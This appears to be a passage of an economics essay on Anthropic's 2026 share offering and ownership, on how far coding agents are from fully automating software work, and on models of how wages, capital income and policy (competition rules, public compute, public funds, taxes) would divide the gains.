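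Customers can keep using Fable 5.2 during the pause, so they lose only what a better model would have added. They will lose little if OpenAI or Google releases a comparable model, but then the pause will also do less to prevent misuse. Either way, Anthropic gives up sales while it must keep paying for the compute it has committed to buy. Enforcing its existing rules is also expensive. It estimates that customers who broke them provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

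### Who owns the shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It raised $81.3 billion, a record for a first sale of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). To earn 5 percent a year on $1.5 trillion, investors would need yearly profits of $75 billion, nearly as much as the company's whole run rate in October. The share price therefore reflects expectations of much larger profits later, and is little evidence of how much of its customers' spending Anthropic keeps today.

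Most of the loss in Anthropic's accounts is unrelated to selling AI. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and $94 billion of it came from a rise in the value of its own financing. Some early investors had lent it money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at an agreed price. Amazon's notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss for Anthropic even though it spent no cash.

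Amazon and Google have gained most visibly. At the offer price, Amazon's 14.6 percent of Anthropic is worth about $161 billion and Google's 13.4 percent about $147 billion. (These figures imply a total of only $1.1 trillion, so the $1.5 trillion valuation seems to include shares that Anthropic has yet to issue.) The two companies had invested about $51 billion, and Lichtenberg calculates their paper gain at roughly $260 billion. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.6 percent by converting the rest of its notes.

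Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). This rise added about $52 billion to the value of Amazon's and Google's stakes, more than Anthropic had received from all its customers in nine months. The two companies can turn the gain into cash only by selling shares, and they would lose it if the shares fell back to the offer price.

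Seven chip and cloud companies that supply Anthropic also agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares, with Google and Nvidia buying $10 billion each. Anthropic will spend much of what it raises on compute, so some of that money will return to these suppliers as sales. This makes it harder to tell how much of the demand for chips comes from paying users and how much from investors' hopes.

Small investors got a much smaller part. Anthropic set aside for them up to 20 percent of the shares on offer, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). That would be worth about $16 billion, or between 1 and 1.5 percent of the company. More people own shares indirectly, since earlier investors include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar, and fund managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, which invest other people's savings. The filings don't show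 how much of the gain will reach ordinary savers that way.

Anthropic's investors have little control over the company. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes. A company set up by Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, through a special share that gives it no claim on profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders and the trust can therefore accept lower profits to improve safety or lower prices without asking the investors, who would bear most of the cost.

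## If software writing is fully automated

In every case so far, a person decided what the tool should make. Software writing would be fully automated if AI also chose which programs were worth having, designed them, reviewed the code, released it and kept it working for years. For example, the owner of four bakeries might ask only for less wasted bread. The AI would work out that this required a sales forecast, build one, notice in January that the forecast had been wrong over Christmas, and fix it.

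Automating all software writing is much narrower than automating all work. People would still have to fit pipes and clean hospitals, unless robots had improved as much as software.

### How close today's systems are

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. In October, agents finished without human help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

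These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and OpenAI warns that this choice may have changed since March. They are also far below what an unattended project would need. If a project consisted of ten tasks and any failure ruined it, an agent that succeeded at 46 percent of tasks would finish the project about once in 2,400 attempts. With a success rate of 79 percent, it would have a 9 percent chance of finishing, and with 99 percent, a 90 percent chance. Real projects are more forgiving because an agent can test its work and try again, but someone who catches the failures is still very valuable.

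Google DeepMind's figures are similar. AI writes most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

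Choosing what to work on has been harder to automate, though this is starting to change. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement. When interviewers asked about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers said people had come up with them. But they also said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

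### When only the code is unlimited

A small model shows why the remaining human work matters so much:

Y = (0.5 X^−3 + 0.5 H^−3)^(−1/3)

Y is finished software, X is code, and H is the human work of deciding, reviewing and releasing. The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, the value that best fitted Demirer and colleagues' data on autocomplete. X and H both start at 1, so Y does too. If X doubles, X^−3 falls to one eighth, the bracket falls from 1 to 0.5625, and Y rises to 1.21.

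If employers compete for both inputs, each unit of code or human work earns what one more unit would add to output. Income then divides like this, measured in units of software:

| Code | Finished software | Income from code | Income from human work | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.13 | 1.08 | 89% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.02 | 1.23 | 98% |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 0 | 1.26 | 100% |

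Twice as much code yields only 21 percent more software, and unlimited code only 26 percent more. But people's income more than doubles, because they supply the only thing that is scarce. Real reviewers would probably gain less, since high pay would draw more people into the job, which would raise output and bring pay back down.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls such stages weak links. When tasks depend on one another, a huge improvement in one achieves little until the others catch up. The same arithmetic applies to the whole economy. If software accounted for 2 percent of everything that goes into production, and the elasticity were again 0.25, unlimited software would raise total output by less than 1 percent. That estimate is almost certainly too low for AI, because a system that could run software projects alone could also do much other office work.

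### When AI does the human part too

Now suppose AI can decide, review and release as well as people can. There are ten units of code and ten units of this other work, and AI does nine of the latter. Output is 10, and adding more code and more of the other work raises output without limit. People still do one unit of work and earn 0.5 for it, or 5 percent of output.

Programmers' income is now back where it started, and less than half of what it was when people were the bottleneck. They could therefore gain a lot from AI for several years and then lose most of it. If software also became cheaper relative to food and rent, their income of 0.5 would buy less of both than it did at the start.

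The other 95 percent is the return to AI. If many suppliers compete to provide AI, they have to cut prices, and most of the benefit reaches buyers. If AI needs something scarce, such as compute, the owners of that scarce resource can keep more.

### How far the history of computing applies

Most AI use is metered, unlike compilers and spreadsheets. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At the median rate, an outside firm would pay about $600,000 per person for a 250-day working year. But prices for a given level of ability are falling very fast, so metering mostly affects firms that need the newest models.

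AI also runs mostly on other people's machines, as cloud software does. Cheap cloud computing helped new firms in China even though they owned no servers. But a firm that rents servers still runs its own program on them, which can be better than a rival's. If the supplier's AI also decides what to build, a rival can rent the same AI and get nearly the same decisions. The firm would have to stand out through something else, such as its site, its customers or its private data.

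The makers of AI can use it to compete with their customers, as some earlier technology suppliers did. Microsoft sold both Windows and Excel, and AWS sold its own version of Elastic's search program. But neither could enter every market its customers served. If software writing were fully automated, an AI maker could enter far more of its customers' markets, at least where the product is mainly software.

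AI companies can also use AI to build the next AI. Programmers have long used compilers to make better compilers, but this never put one compiler company far ahead of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were speeding up its research. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's results on well-defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI probably explained most of the increase, as The Rundown AI reports. The plausible range was 1.5 to 2.8 times. At the central estimate, a company would gain about 11 months on its rivals every year if they had not sped up too.

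METR did not run a controlled experiment, and the published report omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as showing no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several possible bottlenecks, including a shortage of computing power, which would limit how many of an AI agent's proposed experiments a laboratory could run.

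Google DeepMind has given mixed evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. October's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole. In late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be right if AI does a lot of the work but the overall pace has changed too little to measure.

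The largest change from the past would be that people no longer direct the tool. Spreadsheets reduced work for bookkeepers but increased it for accountants, because someone still had to choose which questions to ask. If AI chooses the questions too, more demand for software may not create more work for people. How much of the history applies depends heavily on whether people keep part of the job.

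### Will people keep part of the job?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, expect people to keep doing software work. They divide that work into three layers, which are deciding, executing and delivering. AI compresses the executing layer, but they argue that better models alone will not remove the other two.

Part of their evidence is that the much-publicised AI layoffs mostly had other causes. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder attributed the cuts to AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was short of money. In March 2025, New York State began asking companies that report mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was involved. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, one company had ticked it, for 46 of about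 25,000 workers.

Companies may prefer not to blame AI on an official form, though some blame it when speaking to investors. Still, this is good evidence that AI had not caused mass layoffs by the spring of 2026. It is weaker evidence about a future in which AI can do the deciding and delivering. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the effect of AI shows up in slower hiring, which layoff notices don't record.

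Their argument is most convincing where something other than the model's ability prevents full automation. If a hospital's insurer requires a named engineer to approve every change to the program that sets drug doses, the hospital will still need an engineer even if the model improves. But one engineer might approve the work of fifty agents, so people can keep a stage of the work even if it employs very few of them.

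*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the lasting limit on growth will be the cost of having people check work, rather than the cost of automating it, and that people will move into setting goals, checking results and accepting liability. OpenAI provided an early example in October. The day after releasing its mathematical manuscripts, it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

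But checking gets easier too. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a computer confirm each step, so AI can produce a proof together with the means of checking it. A bakery's stock program is harder to check because nobody has written down exactly what a good result is, but an agent could still compare the program's forecasts with the bread left over each evening. People are likely to remain necessary longest where mistakes take years to show up, or where customers disagree about what counts as a mistake.

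People could also still be needed for physical work after software writing is fully automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour remains necessary, even with unlimited compute, if there is at least one essential physical task that no amount of compute can do. If compute is limited, it is enough that automating the task would take too much compute. Programmers could move into physical jobs, though their skills might be worth little there, and their arrival would tend to hold down pay.

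### What wages would depend on

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models what would happen if AI could do every kind of job. The paper separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy and advancing science are examples of bottleneck work, while hospitality and literature are examples of supplementary work. As compute grows without limit, AI takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside AI, and some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

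In the simplest case, where AI does some of every job and all workers have the same skill, his equation for output becomes

Y = A(Q + cH)

Q is the economy's compute, H is the number of workers, c is the compute needed to replace one of them, and A is what a unit of compute produces. A worker earns A × c, the value of the compute that an employer saves by hiring a person.

Suppose a unit of compute produces $5,000 a year, and replacing a worker takes ten units. Each worker then earns $50,000. With 100 workers and 1,000 units of compute, output is $10 million and workers get half. If compute grows to 99,000 units, output rises to $500 million. Workers still earn $50,000 each, but their share falls to 1 percent and the owners of compute get the rest.

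Wages don't fall to zero in this model, because compute always has another valuable use. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, because employers would otherwise automate their work. According to the paper, as quoted in Fortune (2026), much of today's work "may never be automated" because compute has better uses. People doing that work would keep their jobs but would not share in the growth.

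By Restrepo's own figures, the labour share has a long way to fall. He puts the world's present computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain's at up to 10^18. At 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second each, eight billion brains would have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all the world's computers. If computing capacity grew as fast as it did from 1980 to 2007, when it rose a thousandfold, computers would need 35 to 62 years to match them. But comparisons with the brain are a poor guide to particular jobs. A coding agent can already do some of a programmer's work for a few dollars, so programmers' pay could fall decades before the national labour share came near zero.

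Restrepo also concludes that average wages would be higher than before AI. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply in *Discussion* that he compares full automation with no automation, whereas real workers would be moving from partial to full automation. The difference matters in the small model above, where people's income under full automation is 0.5, which is no lower than at the start but less than half of what they earned when only coding was automated.

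Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. They cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The cost of a given level of performance from language models has recently fallen much faster, by a factor of about 13 a year. A task that now costs a thousand times as much with AI as with a person would reach the same cost in ten years if AI's cost halved each year, but in less than three at the faster rate. Better algorithms can make up for slower improvement in chips, though nobody knows for how long.

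Other scarce resources could limit growth, and their owners could collect the income. Thompson and colleagues mention rare-earth minerals, which software cannot create.

### Who owns the machines

If most income goes to capital, it matters much more who owns that capital. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that inequality could then grow for as long as full automation lasted. In the past, machines needed workers, so wages rose as a country accumulated machines, which limited inequality. Machines that could do everything would remove that limit. Richer people also save a larger share of their income, so their wealth would grow faster. Trammell and Patel therefore favour heavy, progressive taxes on capital.

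Saving widens the gap even between two people who both earn 10 percent a year on their investments. Suppose one starts with $1 million and reinvests all the income, while the other starts with $10,000 and spends four fifths of the income. After 30 years, the first has about $17.4 million and the second about $18,100. The first person's wealth has grown from 100 times the second's to more than 960 times.

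One objection is that people will continue to want some things from other people. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom people watch for the human struggle even though a machine could run faster. If richer societies spent more of their income on such things, more of it would return to workers. But the most popular athletes and performers already take most of the money, so this might not help the average worker much.

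The gap between owners and everyone else might also stop growing. Fortunes shrink when heirs divide or spend them, and competition can lower returns. The argument also assumes that machines can do nearly all work. If AI automated software but left construction and nursing to people, cheap software could raise pay in those jobs, because the supply of workers in them would then limit output.

Political power could make the problem worse. Restrepo assumes that markets pay people what their work adds to output. Thompson and colleagues warn that shareholders of AI companies might gain enough political power to change how society divides income, and that people might need government transfers to live well. These transfers would be hardest to win if the people who had to pay for them had the most influence.

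### Could everyone be a producer?

Jerry Davis, a professor at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful. In *Will the AI revolution be democratized?* (2026), he imagines plumbers, coffee-shop owners, accountants and graphic artists in Detroit describing the tools they need and getting them at once. They could stop paying for products such as QuickBooks and work for themselves.

How much they gained would depend on the work that was left, and the people whose work changed most would not always gain most. A plumber who spends 5 hours of a 40-hour week on paperwork could do at most 14 percent more plumbing if software did all of it, and customers would still need a plumber. An accountant could automate far more of the job, but so could the clients, and some of them would stop paying for an accountant.

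Davis also sees the weakness in this scenario: the producers would depend on Anthropic or a similar company, which in turn depends on Google and Amazon. He points to public and cooperative alternatives such as Apertus, an open model that Swiss research institutions trained on a public supercomputer. A public model could be useful without being the best. If it could write a plumber's booking program for almost nothing, a private supplier could not charge much for the same job.

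A public model would be less useful where people compete directly with users of a stronger one. Someone also has to keep paying for the supercomputer as the leading companies improve. Apertus has a permissive licence, so a large company could build a closed product on it.

### Three possible markets for AI

Who would gain from full automation depends on who sells AI and whether they sell their best models. For example, a program might cost $1,000 if people made it and $20 in compute if the best AI made it. In Nordhaus's formula, the price is $20 plus the supplier's share of the $980 saving. In the table, that share is 7 percent for competing suppliers, which is his estimate, and half for a few powerful suppliers, which is an assumption for illustration. In the third case, the company with the best AI sells only the finished program, and its rivals have to use a year-old AI that needs 13 times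 as much compute, which costs $260.

| | Many rival suppliers | A few powerful suppliers | Best AI kept in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the program | $89 | $510 | Just under $260 |
| Kept by the AI company | $69 | $490 | Almost $240 |
| Saved by the buyer | $911 | $490 | A little over $740 |

If many suppliers compete, most of the savings would go to the firms that buy software. Those firms would pass much of the savings on to their own customers, because their competitors would save too. New firms could start with very little money, and large firms would lose the advantage of having big software teams. Large firms would keep their shops, brands and customer records, which could become more valuable. Chip makers and cloud companies could still earn large rents if compute stayed scarce, even if many companies sold models.

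If there are only a few powerful suppliers, their shareholders gain much more and users gain less. The suppliers could also charge different customers different prices. A bank that would save $10 million with a program might pay far more for it than a charity that used the same amount of compute. That might be good for the charity, but a start-up with a very profitable use for AI would have to give up more of its profit.

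In the third market, buyers do surprisingly well on this one program because the older AI limits what the owner of the newer one can charge. If the older AI couldn't make the program, the owner could charge just under $1,000. So a company that is a few months ahead poses little risk to buyers, but the risk is much greater if it is several years ahead. A company that far ahead could also choose which industries to enter, leaving other firms with the least profitable work, and its staff and shareholders would gain most.

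In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team to keep using the leading agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that a company would have a large advantage if it had such tools and others did not.

The market could also vary by type of work. Dozens of companies might sell AI that can write a booking program, three might sell AI that can run a bank's systems, and one might have AI that can design new medicines and keep it for its own use.

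### What governments could change

Regulators could use competition rules to hold down the price of AI by making it easier to switch suppliers, stopping cloud companies from favouring their own models, or blocking a merger between two leading AI companies. These measures would move money from suppliers to buyers, but they would not help programmers whose work had lost its value.

A government could widen access to computing power by renting or building data centres and letting universities, small firms and public model projects use them cheaply. This would help people who have a good use for AI but can't pay for it. When chips are scarce, though, a government that buys more of them leaves fewer for everyone else and may push up the price.

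Wider share ownership would give more people part of the profits. A government could put money into a public fund that owned shares in AI companies and paid every citizen a dividend. The fund would pay the most if a few powerful suppliers dominated the market, and very little if competition made suppliers pass the gains on to buyers. It could lose a lot of money if it bought shares at prices already based on expectations of huge profits.

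Taxes could reach income that the other measures missed, including the rents of landowners and chip makers. A tax on each use of AI would raise its price for bakeries as well as banks, while a tax on unusually high profits would fall mostly on the owners. Only a few countries have leading AI companies to tax. Other countries could tax their own landowners and shareholders, but they would benefit mainly through low prices unless governments agreed to share the revenue.
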